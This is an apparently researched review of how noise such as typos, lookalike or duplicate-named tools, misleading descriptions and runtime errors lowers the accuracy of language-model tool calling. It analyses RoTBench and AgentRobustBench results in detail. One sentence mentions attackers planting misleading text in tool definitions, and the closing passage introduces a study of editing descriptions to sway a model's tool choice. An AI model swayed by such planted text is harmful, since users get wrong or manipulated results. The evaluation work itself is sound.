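# How noise in tool definitions and tool results affects tool calling by language models

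## How a language model calls a tool, and where noise enters

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot look up today's weather, search a company's database or send an email, so developers connect it to tools, which are software functions. The model writes which function to run and with what inputs, and an application runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. Developers call this tool calling or function calling. An agent is a system that repeats this cycle to finish a task.

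*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the usual benchmark for tool calling (a fixed set of test cases with known answers), the requests are well formed, no two tools are easy to confuse, and every tool works. Deployed systems often don't meet these conditions, because users mistype, tool authors write vague or wrong descriptions, and servers time out. Noise is the general term for such problems, and it covers errors, ambiguity and irrelevant material in the tool descriptions, the user's request or the tool results.

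### One request, from tool list to answer

Suppose a user asks an assistant for the current weather in New York. Along with the question, the application sends the model a tool list, which holds the definitions of all the tools available for that request. A tool definition is everything the model sees about one tool: its name, its description, and the names, types and descriptions of its parameters, the inputs that the tool accepts. This one follows an example in the Model Context Protocol specification, with shorter wording and an extra parameter for units:

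```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Current weather for one location",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "City name or zip code"
      },
      "units": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Optional: celsius or fahrenheit"
      }
    },
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}
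```

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard for connecting applications to tools. Someone publishes a server, a program that offers one or more tools. An application fetches the server's tool definitions, adds them to its tool list, and sends any calls back to that server. According to Anthropic's post *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers now download the MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year. These figures count downloads rather than users, but the standard is plainly in wide use.

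MCP matters for noise because it separates the people who write tool definitions from the people who choose the model. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes how companies used to design and test their tools and agents together. An MCP server's developer instead writes one set of definitions for every model and application, and cannot know which other tools will be listed with them.

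Given the tool list and the question, the model writes a structured call:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "arguments": { "location": "New York" }
}
```

The layout of a call varies from model to model. Some models write a call that looks like a line of Python, while others write one line for the action and another for its input. Every call contains a tool name and a value for each chosen parameter. The application reads the call, finds the tool with that name and passes the values on. In the worked example of Model Context Protocol (2026), the current version of the specification, the server returns a short text (72°F, partly cloudy) and an error flag set to false. The application adds this text to the conversation and runs the model again, which then writes an answer for the user.

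The application finds a tool by its exact name. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends treating names as case-sensitive, so a call to `Get_Weather` would not match `get_weather`. The description tells the model what the tool does, but the application doesn't check whether it is true, and the same code runs even if it is vague or wrong. *RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the name as a label and the description as the guide to use. In its example, a weather tool is renamed "ABC" but still works as before and has a description that explains it. A model that used the tool properly under its old name fails to do so under the new one. Models evidently rely a good deal on names, which is a weakness when the names are uninformative.

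### Three stages, and how each can fail

Ye and colleagues divide writing a call into three stages. Tool selection is choosing which tool to call. Parameter identification is choosing which of that tool's parameters to supply. The model must supply all the mandatory ones and any optional ones the request needs. Argument filling, which the paper calls "content filling", is giving each chosen parameter its value. The model writes the whole call without stopping between stages, so the division is mainly a way to locate errors. Each stage also depends on the ones before it, so correct arguments don't help if the model has chosen the wrong tool.

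Tool selection fails on the weather request if the list also includes a `get_forecast` tool and the model calls it, giving the user tomorrow's weather. It also fails if the model writes `getWeather`, which is not the name of any tool, or makes up a temperature without calling a tool.

Even after choosing the right tool, the model can fail at parameter identification. It can leave out `location`, or supply a parameter called `city`, a sensible name that this tool doesn't define. A subtler error is omitting `units` when the user asked for Celsius. Argument filling fails when the model sends "York" for "New York", copies the user's misspelling of the city, or sends "NYC" to a service that accepts only full names and zip codes.

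Some of these errors are much easier to catch than others. Checking the call against the tool definition will catch an unknown tool name or a missing required parameter, and the application can then send the model an error message and let it try again. The check won't catch a call to `get_forecast` for New York or a call to `get_weather` for York, because both calls are valid. They also return real weather, so the user has no obvious reason to doubt the answer.

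Models learn to write tool calls mainly through two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train an existing model on examples that pair a request and a tool list with the correct call, and the model learns to reproduce such calls. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own calls, a scoring rule gives credit for features such as the right tool name and parameters, and training makes high-scoring calls more likely. Under either method, training only on tidy definitions gives a model little practice with untidy ones.

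### Where noise enters

Much of the public evidence on real failures comes from bug reports that developers post on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Zhou and colleagues matched 22 kinds of noise to such reports or to published studies. They rechecked every report, replaced two that did not fit, and acknowledge that the reports for four kinds are only loosely related. A bug report shows that a failure happened, but not how often such failures happen. For some kinds of noise, Microsoft's survey helps estimate the frequency. Its researchers launched 1,470 MCP servers from two public registries, recorded their tool definitions, and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, plan test calls to the tools.

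Noise can enter with the user's request. Zhou and colleagues cite a case from the agent framework LlamaIndex in which a user mistyped a word, the model copied the misspelling into the tool name, and the application crashed because no tool had that name. In a second LlamaIndex report, a user asked the system to "summarise the document" and the model called a tool for searching documents instead of the one meant for summaries. The developers fixed this by rewriting the tool descriptions. Zhou and colleagues file this report under both the wording of requests and the wording of descriptions, which seems right because the problem was a mismatch between the two.

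Tool names can also collide when an application uses several servers. The MCP specification calls for unique names only within a server, so two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. Microsoft found 775 tools with name collisions in its catalogue, and `search` appeared on 32 servers. Most applications connect to only a few servers, so a collision in any one application is less likely than the total suggests.

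When two tools share a name, the result depends on the software. Zhou and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's kit for building agents hung indefinitely after two servers registered the same tool name. Microsoft describes the same kit as raising an error, though the two accounts may concern different versions. The interfaces through which companies sell access to their models reject tool lists with duplicate names, according to Microsoft's *Tool-space Interference*, a talk on the same survey. In all these cases, the request fails before the model chooses a tool. A clash that the software lets through may be worse. In *MCP tools with name conflicts aren't routed correctly*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, users describe connecting both GitHub and the project tracker Jira, which each offer a `create_issue` tool. One user had to turn off Jira to get GitHub to work.

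Unique names can still be easy to confuse. Microsoft's catalogue includes `web_search`, `search_web`, `google_search`, `websearch` and many similar names. A lookalike tool is a wrong tool whose name or function resembles that of the right one. Longer tool lists are likely to contain more lookalikes. Most servers in the survey had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256 and the next ten had more than 100 each. OpenAI accepts at most 128 tools and advises developers to aim for fewer than 20. Models can also confuse tools in a short list. Zhou and colleagues point to a server for the Postgres database with only nine related tools, whose descriptions were so vague that models picked the wrong one.

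A description can also be clear and false. The airline tools in tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, included `search_onestop_flight`, which looked up flights with one stop but had a description about direct flights. A model that relied on the description rather than the name would call it for a traveller who wanted no stops. Zhou and colleagues cite the resulting bug report, in which the agent chose the wrong one of two similar tools. Some noise is evidently already present in benchmarks that their users assume are clean.

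Parameter descriptions can mislead in the same way, so a model can follow the definition exactly and still fail. An MCP server for Loki, a system that stores software logs, had a time parameter whose description gave "1h ago" as the default. Models sent the string "1h ago", but the code accepted only `-1h`, `now` or a full timestamp. The models used the right tool and parameter, so the failure was only in argument filling, and it was entirely the definition's fault.

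The Loki server rejected the call, but a server for NetBox, which keeps records of network equipment, failed without returning an error. One of its filters had a misleading description, and calls that relied on it returned every record instead of the filtered subset. Someone who asked how many switches were in one building could get the count for the whole company. Only the size of the result could have alerted the model or the application to the problem.

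An attacker can plant misleading text in a tool definition, but unlike accidental noise, that text is worded to do as much harm as possible.

The last place noise can enter is the tool's result. The simplest form is a runtime error, a failed call such as a timeout or a refused login. MCP has an error flag for these, but servers often leave it unset. Microsoft's researchers received 5,983 results without an error flag, and GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of them (59%) described an error in their text. This probably overstates the problem in ordinary use, because many servers need a login that the automated tests did not have, and because a language model did the judging. Still, an application cannot rely on the flag, so the model has to recognise a failure from the wording, which may not help much. One search tool failed with the message "error: job", and another returned advice to retry with "0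 or fewer IDs".

Results can also be correct but far too long. Half of the tools that Microsoft called successfully returned 98 tokens or fewer (a token is a word or part of one), but the tool with the longest results averaged 557,766 tokens, more than GPT-5 could take in at once. An error in a result can also carry over into the next call, because the result often supplies that call's arguments. For example, under the July 2026 version of MCP, a server that needs to keep information between calls can issue an identifier, which the model then passes back as an argument (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

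A better model could not have prevented every failure in these reports. In LangChain, another agent framework, requests had no time limit by default, so an application could wait forever. In another LangChain report, Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, returned badly formed data and the tool call silently disappeared. In both cases the model received no message, so it had nothing to respond to. A time limit would turn the first failure into an ordinary runtime error, and the model could then try again, switch to another tool or give up.

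## Testing with corrupted tool and parameter names

Bug reports show that noise breaks tool calls, but not how much a given kind of noise lowers a given model's accuracy. Measuring this requires running the same request with and without the noise. Testers usually take test cases with known answers and make a controlled change, called a perturbation, to each. The clean score is the model's accuracy on the unchanged cases, and the noisy score is its accuracy on the changed ones. The drop is the clean score minus the noisy score, in percentage points.

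RoTBench (Ye et al., 2024) corrupts the names of tools and parameters but leaves their descriptions unchanged, so a careful reader of the tool list could still work out the correct call.

### Building the noisy cases

Ye and colleagues started from ToolEyes, their earlier evaluation system, which covers seven scenarios such as real-time search, personal life and financial transactions. They randomly drew 15 user queries from each scenario, 105 in all, and labelled the correct calls by hand. The data include 568 tools, but each query has its own tool list. Some lists hold only two tools besides `ask_to_user` and `finish`, which let the model ask the user a question or end the task.

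The 105 queries with their original, sensible names form the Clean environment. Four noisy environments use the same queries. Here is what each perturbation could do to the weather tool and its `location` parameter (the corrupted names are illustrations, made by the benchmark's rules):

| Environment | Perturbation | `get_weather` becomes | `location` becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | insertion | `get_weaQther` | `locaRtion` |
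| Slight | omission | `get_wether` | `locaton` |
| Slight | substitution | `get_weatker` | `locavion` |
| Medium | reversal | `rehtaew_teg` | `noitacol` |
| Medium | nonsense | `bXqtLw` | `kPz` |
| Heavy | exchange | `send_email`, another tool's name | `units`, another parameter's name |
| Heavy | addendum | (no change) | (no change, but the tool gains a mandatory parameter, `vqe`) |
| Union | one of each kind | `rehtaew_teg` | `locaton` |

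Slight, Medium and Heavy each have 210 cases, because every query appears once with noise in the tool names and once with noise in the parameters. For Slight and Medium, the testers corrupt the names of a random half of the tools, or of a random half of each tool's parameters. A misspelling changes at most a third of the characters. In Heavy's tool-name cases, they shuffle all the tool names in the list, so the names no longer match their descriptions. In its parameter cases, they pick half of the tools, then either shuffle parameter names or add a mandatory parameter with a meaningless name and a description that specifies the short string to supply. Union has 105 cases, each with noise in both the tool names and the parameters. The five environments have 840 cases in total.

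These rules make the environments' intended scale from mild to severe uneven. Half of the Slight and Medium cases have no noise in the tool names. In the other half, if the draw is purely random, the right tool keeps its original name about half the time. So the tool the model needs has a corrupted name in only about a quarter of the cases in either environment. Some of the rest may even be easier than the clean version, since a tool still called `get_weather` stands out among gibberish names.

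### Scoring a call

The benchmark has one score for each of the three stages of writing a call. Let $t$ be the tool that the model calls and $\hat{t}$ the correct one. Let $P$ be the set of parameters that the model supplies and $\hat{P}$ the correct set. For each of the $N$ parameters to fill, $c_i$ is the model's value and $\hat{c}_i$ the correct value. The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ stands for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The scores for tool selection, parameter identification and argument filling are then:

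$$s_{TS} = \mathbb{I}(t = \hat{t})$$

$$s_{PI} = s_{TS} \cdot \mathbb{I}(P = \hat{P})$$

$$s_{CF} = s_{PI} \cdot \mathbb{I}(c_i = \hat{c}_i \text{ for all } i = 1, \dots, N)$$

Each stage's score is multiplied by the score of the stage before it, because a call works or fails as a whole. For example, a call to `get_forecast` for the current weather in New York has the correct parameter and value but the wrong tool, so it scores zero on all three stages. Without the multiplication, it would get full marks for the parameter and the value.

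The last score is therefore the accuracy of the whole call, and "full-call score" is a plainer name for it. If the user also asked for Celsius and the model left out `units`, the call scores 1 for tool selection and 0 on the later scores. Adding an unneeded optional parameter has the same effect, because the two sets must be equal. Three university students, working from the same tool documentation as the models, got only 74.29% of full calls right in the Clean environment.

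### The results for the models of 2023

Ye and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, along with four small open models trained specifically for tool use, two versions each of ToolLLaMA-2-7B and NexusRaven-13B. The six-model averages in the table are calculated from the published scores.

| | Clean | Slight | Medium | Heavy | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool selection (%)** | | | | | |
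| GPT-4 | 80.00 | 77.14 | 84.29 | 60.00 | 58.10 |
| Average of six models | 70.16 | 64.76 | 65.95 | 52.14 | 49.84 |
| People | 88.57 | 88.57 | 88.57 | 85.71 | 85.71 |
| **Full call (%)** | | | | | |
| GPT-4 | 40.00 | 35.71 | 46.19 | 25.24 | 30.48 |
| Average of six models | 27.30 | 24.37 | 25.95 | 16.91 | 17.62 |
| People | 74.29 | 74.29 | 71.43 | 68.57 | 71.43 |

Between Clean and Union, GPT-4's tool selection score fell from 80.00% to 58.10%. The average for the six models fell by 20.32 points, while the human score fell by 2.86 points. Scores didn't fall steadily across the noise levels. GPT-4 did better in Medium than in Clean, which is less surprising given how few Medium cases have a corrupted name on the right tool.

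Noise in tool names hurt more than noise in parameters. Ye and colleagues compared the tool-name half and the parameter half of each environment with Clean. Tool-name noise lowered scores at every stage. Parameter noise barely affected tool selection, as expected, and did less damage than tool-name noise even at the later stages, where the model has to use the corrupted parameter names. Models scored higher on average in Union than in the half of Heavy with shuffled tool names, even though Union has noise in both tool names and parameters. Only some Union cases involve shuffling, so a name that points to the wrong tool seems to be worse than a name that means nothing.

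They also gave GPT-4 worked examples, which were the first two rounds of interaction for the same query, and scored the call it wrote in the third round. Its average full-call score over the five environments rose by 22.91 points, from about 35.5% to 58.4%. The standard deviation across environments also rose, from 8.14 to 12.56 points. They conclude that examples improve performance but not robustness. That is right in percentage points, but relative to the average score, the standard deviation changed little, from 23% to 21%. By that measure, GPT-4 was about as stable with the examples as without them.

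The gain may not carry over to newer models either. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested three newer commercial models on clean cases, and all three chose tools less accurately in the third round than in the first. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy, for example, fell from 83.3% to 64.3%. But a third call is a different task from a first call, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the examples.

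### Where the accuracy went

Because each score includes the stages before it, a fall in the full-call score doesn't show which stage failed. Dividing each score by the previous one does. With 105 cases in both Clean and Union, the percentages convert to whole numbers of cases:

| | Right tool | Right parameters, given the right tool | Right values, given the right parameters | Full call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
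| GPT-4, Clean | 84 of 105 (80.0%) | 55 of 84 (65.5%) | 42 of 55 (76.4%) | 40.0% |
| GPT-4, Union | 61 of 105 (58.1%) | 41 of 61 (67.2%) | 32 of 41 (78.0%) | 30.5% |
| Six models, Clean | 442 of 630 (70.2%) | 274 of 442 (62.0%) | 172 of 274 (62.8%) | 27.3% |
| Six models, Union | 314 of 630 (49.8%) | 187 of 314 (59.6%) | 111 of 187 (59.4%) | 17.6% |

GPT-4's loss in Union came from tool selection. Once it had the right tool, it chose and filled parameters as well as it did in Clean. In Clean, it picked the right tool in 84 cases and made a fully correct call in 42 of them, or half. In Union, it picked the right tool in 61 cases, so the same rate would give about 30 correct calls, and it made 32. For the six models together, the same calculation gives 122 correct calls, and they made 111, so tool selection accounts for roughly four-fifths of the loss.

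The 61 cases that got past tool selection in Union are probably not a fair sample of the original 84. Queries with an obvious tool may also tend to have obvious parameters, and these queries are the most likely to get past tool selection despite the noise. If so, the Union rates of 67.2% and 78.0% come from an easier set of cases, and the noise may have harmed the later stages in ways these rates don't show. A tester with the individual results can compare only the cases where the model chose the right tool both with and without the noise. Another option is to name the right tool in the prompt and score the rest of the call.

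In Heavy, noise also affected the stages after tool selection. When GPT-4 chose the right tool, it identified the parameters in 69 of 126 cases (54.8%), compared with 65.5% in Clean. Some loss is expected because half of the Heavy cases have shuffled or added parameters. GPT-4's success rate on full calls fell 14.8 points from Clean to Heavy, with about 10 points due to tool selection and most of the rest due to parameter identification.

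### How much 105 cases can show

The 105 queries are a sample of all the requests a tester might have used, and another 105 would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for a score $p$ on $n$ queries. With 105 queries, it is 3.9 points for a score of 80% and 4.8 points for a score of 58.1%. The difference between the two scores therefore has a standard error of 6.2 points and a 95% margin of about twice that, or 12 points either way.

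GPT-4's 21.9-point drop in tool selection is well outside this margin, though the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 34 points. The drops of four other models also exceed their margins. The exception is the first version of NexusRaven, which fell by 12.4 points with a margin of 13.4. GPT-4's full-call drop is 9.5 points with a margin of 12.9, so on this calculation chance alone could explain it.

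This calculation treats Clean and Union as separate samples, but they contain the same queries, so a matched test, which counts only the cases whose outcome changed, suits them better. GPT-4 had ten fewer correct calls in Union. Chance is a very unlikely explanation if ten calls went from right to wrong and none the other way, but quite a likely one if 25 went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. The drop would meet the usual threshold for statistical significance if no more than about 26 of the 105 outcomes changed, counting both directions. The published averages don't show how many changed, so anyone building a benchmark like this should keep the result of every case.

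Ye and colleagues ran Welch's analysis of variance on the full-call scores across all five environments and found statistically significant differences for every model except the first version of NexusRaven. That model got only 2 of its 105 clean calls right, so its score had little room to fall, and its steady scores don't show that it is robust. The differences for GPT-4 were clearly significant, but they partly reflect its high score in the Medium environment, which is not evidence that noise does harm.

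The human scores need more caution than the models'. Every human score, in all five environments and at all three stages, is a multiple of 1/35, which suggests that each is based on 35 cases, though Ye and colleagues don't give the number. If so, the fall of 2.86 points amounts to one case, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way. People may have lost nothing, or nearly as much as GPT-4. The gap within Union is safer to rely on, because people chose the right tool in 85.71% of cases and GPT-4 in 58.10%, a difference too large to be due to chance even with 35 cases.

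The paper also breaks the results down by scenario, with 15 queries each, so one clean case is worth 6.67 percentage points. In one scenario, ToolLLaMA-2-7B-v1's full-call score rose from 20% in Clean to 40% in Union, or from three correct calls to six. A difference of three calls is too small to need an explanation.

### When the model corrects the name

Both GPT models scored lower in Slight, where half of the names have small misspellings, than in Medium, where half are backwards or random. The gap in tool selection was 10 points for GPT-3.5, slightly more than chance would readily produce, and 7 points for GPT-4, slightly less. Ye and colleagues read the outputs and traced the lower scores to the models correcting misspelled names. In one case the list contained a tool called `predOict_aTge`, clearly described as predicting people's ages from their names. GPT-3.5 called `predict_age`,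 and the call failed because no tool had that name.

GPT-4 made the same kind of error, turning `get_activty_by_ye` into `get_activity_by_type`. It also supplied `symbols` for a parameter registered as `ymbols`. A reversed or random name has no obvious correction, so the model has to copy it exactly.

These corrections caused 29 of GPT-3.5's 86 tool-selection errors in Slight (33.72%) and 14 of GPT-4's 48 (29.17%). Counting the corrected names as right raises GPT-3.5's score in Slight from 59.05% to 72.86%, close to its clean score of 75.24%, and GPT-4's from 77.14% to 83.81%, above its clean score. The misspellings therefore made the GPT models worse at copying tool names exactly but had very little effect on their ability to work out which tool to use.

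The distinction matters in practice because a copying error is easy to fix. If the model writes `predict_age`, the application could automatically match it to `predOict_aTge`, which is much closer than any other name in the list. Matching would not correct a call that uses the valid name of the wrong tool.

Copying errors account for only part of the total loss. Ye and colleagues counted how often each model called a nonexistent tool across all environments. GPT-4 did so 23 times, out of 230 tool-selection errors in 840 cases. Most of the other 207 errors were presumably calls to real tools that were wrong for the job. The second version of NexusRaven, which started from a code-writing model and writes its calls as code, never called a nonexistent tool. It scored 76.19% in Slight, compared with 73.33% in Clean. Accurate copying protected it from misspellings but not from the other noise in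 Union, where its score fell by 17 points.

The remaining errors look more like the result of relying on the wrong part of the definition. When a tool called `send_email` has a description about the weather, either the name or the description must be wrong. In RoTBench the name is always wrong, so a model that goes by names will fail. In real tool lists the description can be wrong instead, as with tau-bench's `search_onestop_flight`, where a model that went by the name would have chosen correctly. Going by the description is a sensible rule, and the students seem to have followed it, but a model that doesn't follow it in a shuffled list may still be able to understand descriptions.

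### Later models

Newer models still make these errors, though comparisons with the 2024 results are rough. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *ToLeaP*, a platform for running several tool-use benchmarks with one program, repeated all five environments on dozens of models. Between Clean and Union, tool selection fell from 77.14% to 69.52% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 80.00% to 70.48% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, and from 62.86% to 53.33% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. These drops of 8 to 10 points are less than half the earlier average, and any one of them could be chance. Heavy was another matter. Claude fell to 59.05% and Qwen to 60.48%, about where GPT-4 had been. (The table in *ToLeaP* also has a row for GPT-4o, but all fifteen of its numbers are identical to GPT-4's from 2024, so it is evidently not a new run.)

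Qwen2.5-32B lost most of its correct calls between Clean and Union at parameter identification, the stage where GPT-4 lost none. In Clean, it chose the right tool 84 times and then identified the right parameters in 41 of those cases (48.8%). In Union, it chose the right tool 74 times and identified the right parameters in 23 (31.1%). A developer who generalized from GPT-4's result would fix the tool names and leave Qwen's main weakness unaddressed.

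Scores from different runs can't be compared directly, even for the same model on the same cases. Chen and colleagues report a clean tool selection score of 76.19% for Qwen2.5-7B, but Lee and colleagues report 49.5%. Output format probably explains most of that gap. When Lee and colleagues restricted the model's output to a fixed layout with only valid tool names, its score rose to 78.1%. The measured effect of noise also depends on the set-up. In the Slight environment, Llama 3.1 8B lost under 8 points in Chen and colleagues' run and 21 in Lee and colleagues' run. Lee and colleagues reran the noisy environments only on small models. It is therefore better to take the clean and noisy scores from the same run, with the same prompt and the same program for reading the calls.

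Lee and colleagues report only clean scores for the commercial models of 2025. GPT-4.1-mini chose the right tool in 79.1% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 82.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 83.3%. All three scores are within four points of GPT-4's 80.00% two years earlier, and all are below the students' score. Models had improved a great deal since then, so the benchmark itself may be limiting the scores. Chen and colleagues examined over 3,000 failures across their benchmarks and attributed at least 10% of them to mistakes in the benchmarks. Neither group's results include models from 2026.

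### What the test leaves out

Ye and colleagues scored only the first call, except in the experiment with worked examples. A deployed agent that writes `predict_age` would normally get an error message and a second attempt, so the Slight results probably overstate the harm in actual use. The shuffled-name results are less likely to overstate it, because a call to the wrong tool can return a normal result instead of an error.

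The perturbations also differ from the noise in the bug reports. Few real servers have reversed or randomly reassigned tool names. Developers reported name collisions, lookalike tools, and vague or false descriptions. RoTBench is therefore a better measure of how much a model depends on names than of how often it will fail in a product.

The biggest omission is that the tests never made the descriptions inaccurate. Ye and colleagues justify this by their finding that models understand tools mainly through names rather than the details of the documentation. But the models in those tests always had descriptions to fall back on, so the finding doesn't show how a model performs when the description is wrong, as it was for the Loki server's time parameter.

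## Testing single calls with misleading descriptions, lookalike tools and runtime errors

Zhou and colleagues built AgentRobustBench around reported bugs. It includes the misleading descriptions and failed calls that RoTBench lacks. An earlier version of the paper, *When Simulation Lies*, called the benchmark RobustBench-TC.

### How the benchmark works

The clean set has 199 requests, each with a known correct call, drawn from five existing benchmarks: 74 from API-Bank, 51 from ToolEyes, 32 from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), and 21 each from RoTBench and ToolAlpaca. The tool lists are short, averaging 2.8 to 7.8 tools depending on the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues then applied each of 22 types of perturbation to every request it fitted, which gave 3,522 perturbed cases.

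They sort the 22 types into four groups, named after parts of a standard mathematical model of an agent that cannot see the full state of its surroundings. "Observation" is what the agent reads, "action" is what it can do, "reward" is how good an action is, and "transition" is what happens after it acts. Here is one example from each group:

| Group (the paper's name) | Types | Clean case | Perturbed case | Correct call |
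|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording (observation) | 4 | "Find the type of gene mutation..." | "Find teh type of gene mutaiton..." | `mutation_type.find` |
| Lookalike tools (action) | 6 | Two tools, including `mutation_type.find` | Four more tools, including `mutation_type.annotate` | `mutation_type.find` |
| Misleading metadata (reward) | 6 | Request to add a lunch to a calendar, with the tool `AddAgenda` | Request also asks for "a cost-effective option", and the list gains `AddAgenda_1` | `AddAgenda` |
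| Runtime errors (transition) | 6 | "What is the capital of Brazil?" | The first call returns a timeout message | `country_info.capital`, called again |

GPT-5-mini paraphrased requests, tool descriptions and parameter descriptions. The older GPT-4o-mini added the typos, because stronger models tended to correct them silently or refuse to add them. Simple rules produced most of the lookalike tools and the changed names in the metadata group. For runtime errors, the test program intercepts the model's first call, returns a fixed error message instead of a result, then runs the model again and scores only the second attempt.

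The parser accepts many output layouts, so models don't lose points for an unusual bracket. The program then compares the tool name and arguments with the correct call, using the rules of each case's original benchmark. For example, API-Bank's rules ignore capitalization, and BFCL's allow optional parameters to be omitted. No language model judges the output. Each case gets a single score for the whole call, so the results don't show which stage failed, as RoTBench's three scores do.

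### The four drops

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenAI's o4-mini and 20 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They trained two of the open models themselves. The averages below are calculated from the published scores, and retention is the noisy score divided by the clean score.

| | Average drop, 21 models (points) | o4-mini accuracy (%) | o4-mini drop (points) | o4-mini retention (%) |
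|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | | 70.9 ± 6.3 | | |
| Rewording | 2.7 | 66.0 | 4.9 ± 7.1 | 93 |
| Lookalike tools | 15.0 | 55.1 | 15.7 ± 7.1 | 78 |
| Misleading metadata | 40.8 | 38.2 | 32.6 ± 7.2 | 54 |
| Runtime errors | 29.3 | 43.2 | 27.6 ± 7.0 | 61 |
| All perturbed cases | | 50.2 ± 1.7 | 20.7 | 71 |

No model dropped more than 5 points on average under rewording. With lookalike tools, 19 of the 21 models dropped between 10 and 20 points. Drops ranged from 32 to 51 points with metadata noise and from 17 to 58 points with runtime noise.

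The intervals are 95% margins from resampling the cases. o4-mini's drop under rewording is within its margin, so it could be due to chance, while the other three drops are well outside theirs. The margin of 1.7 points for all perturbed cases is too narrow because it treats the 3,522 cases as independent, when they are variants of the same 199 requests. A model that can't handle one request will probably fail most of its variants too, so a different set of 199 requests could change the score by more than 1.7 points.

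The four averages are also less informative than they look, because each one combines types with very different results.

### Typos hurt more than paraphrases

Typos in the request lowered accuracy for all 21 models, by 7.7 points on average. Paraphrasing the request lowered it by 2.1 points, paraphrasing the parameter descriptions by 0.7, and paraphrasing the tool descriptions by 0.3. The group average of 2.7 points therefore understates the effect of typos and overstates the effect of reworded definitions.

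Some of the drop in scores from typos may come from the test itself. GPT-4o-mini was told to leave proper nouns unchanged, but in one hospital booking it misspelled the patient's name as "Jonh" and the doctor's as "Dr. Smmith". A model that copies those names fails, and one that corrects them might fail too, depending on the spelling in the answer key. Zhou and colleagues found this case when they had another language model rate 196 of the reworded texts for equivalence with the originals. None scored below 3 out of 5, so such cases are probably uncommon.

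The paraphrases were mild. Many API-Bank requests are long conversations in which GPT-5-mini changed only a phrase, such as "account number" to "account ID". It also had instructions to keep all places, names, numbers and dates. A user who describes the same task in quite different words could cause more errors than these results suggest.

Overall accuracy can also stay the same while individual results change in both directions. ToolRL-Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model trained for tool use, got 127 of 199 cases right with the original tool descriptions and 127 with the paraphrased ones, but not the same 127. In one case, the user wanted to book a meeting with employees who weren't travelling, and the correct call fetched a list of the company's members. The model made that call with the original description, but with the paraphrase it reasoned that the tool couldn't filter by travel and made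 no call. Since the total didn't change, another case must have gone from wrong to right.

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, found larger losses when they rephrased requests and modified the tool lists in BFCL cases. Zhou and colleagues summarize the result as a 13–19% degradation, with many errors due to mismatched parameter values. They don't say what share of the errors were mismatches, which matters because a value can differ from the answer key and still be right. For example, if a rephrased request says "New York City" instead of "New York", a model that copies the new wording would get the right weather from a real service, but a strict scorer would mark the call wrong. Mismatches like this would inflate the loss, so the 13–19% figure should be read as the loss under BFCL's scoring rather than the rate at which users would get wrong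 answers.

Strict matching might also explain part of the gap between this result and AgentRobustBench's 2.1 points for paraphrased requests, because GPT-5-mini had to leave most of the likely values unchanged. A tester can check by running the rejected call and the expected call and comparing their results. If running them is impractical, a person can regrade the calls that have the right tool and parameters but a different value.

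### Duplicate names and similar tools

Five of the six lookalike types add a second tool with exactly the same name as the right one. The copy might have no description, no parameters or the wrong parameters. The model fails when it follows the copy's definition, for example by leaving out arguments because the copy lists none. It can't fail by writing the wrong name, since both tools have the same one.

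o4-mini lost 17 points on these five types together. They match a reported bug, but the companies' interfaces that reject duplicate names would stop such a request before the model saw it. The result applies mainly to applications that paste tool definitions into the prompt as ordinary text, where nothing checks for duplicates.

The remaining type of noise is closer to an overcrowded tool list. GPT-5-mini generated tools that were related to the existing ones but served different purposes. In the gene example, the list grew from two tools to six. Every model lost accuracy, by 3.5 to 12.6 points and 8.5 on average. Some of this loss may be due to the longer list rather than the similarity of the tools. The quality check on reworded texts didn't cover the generated tools, so some of them may be able to complete the task.

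The drop of 8.5 points was measured on the same 199 cases before and after the change, an advantage over most other results for lookalike tools and misleading metadata. Zhou and colleagues say that both groups leave out the ToolEyes cases entirely, but their published counts show that the invented-tool type includes them and the other 11 types don't. Other cases are missing too, since converting the scores back to fractions gives 125 to 133 cases for each duplicate-name type, 102 for four of the metadata types and 144 for the other two.

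For all of these types, the published drop is still measured from the clean score on all 199 cases. Suppose a model gets 80% of the 102 retained cases right when they are clean, but only 60% of the 97 missing ones, for an overall clean score of about 70%. If misleading metadata cuts its accuracy on the retained cases to 50%, the true drop is 30 points, but the published drop would be 20. If the missing cases were easier than the retained ones, the published drop would be too large.

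This could explain why MUA-RL-32B, one of the largest open models tested, scored 68.3% on the clean cases but up to 74.0% with duplicate names. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the extra tools help large models tell the options apart, but the same model lost 6 points on the invented-tool type, which has all 199 cases. The cases missing from the duplicate-name tests may have been harder for it. The individual predictions are public, so anyone can check this by recomputing the clean score on the matching cases.

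### Choosing between equivalent tools

In the metadata group, the model chooses between two versions of one tool. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, studied a simpler choice, between two tools that do the same thing. They took 258 BFCL cases that each had a single tool, made two copies of it with "1" and "2" added to the name, and edited the description of the second copy. For each copy, they measured the share of cases in which the model called it correctly and made no incorrect call to it. A model may call both copies, so the two shares can add up to more than its overall accuracy.

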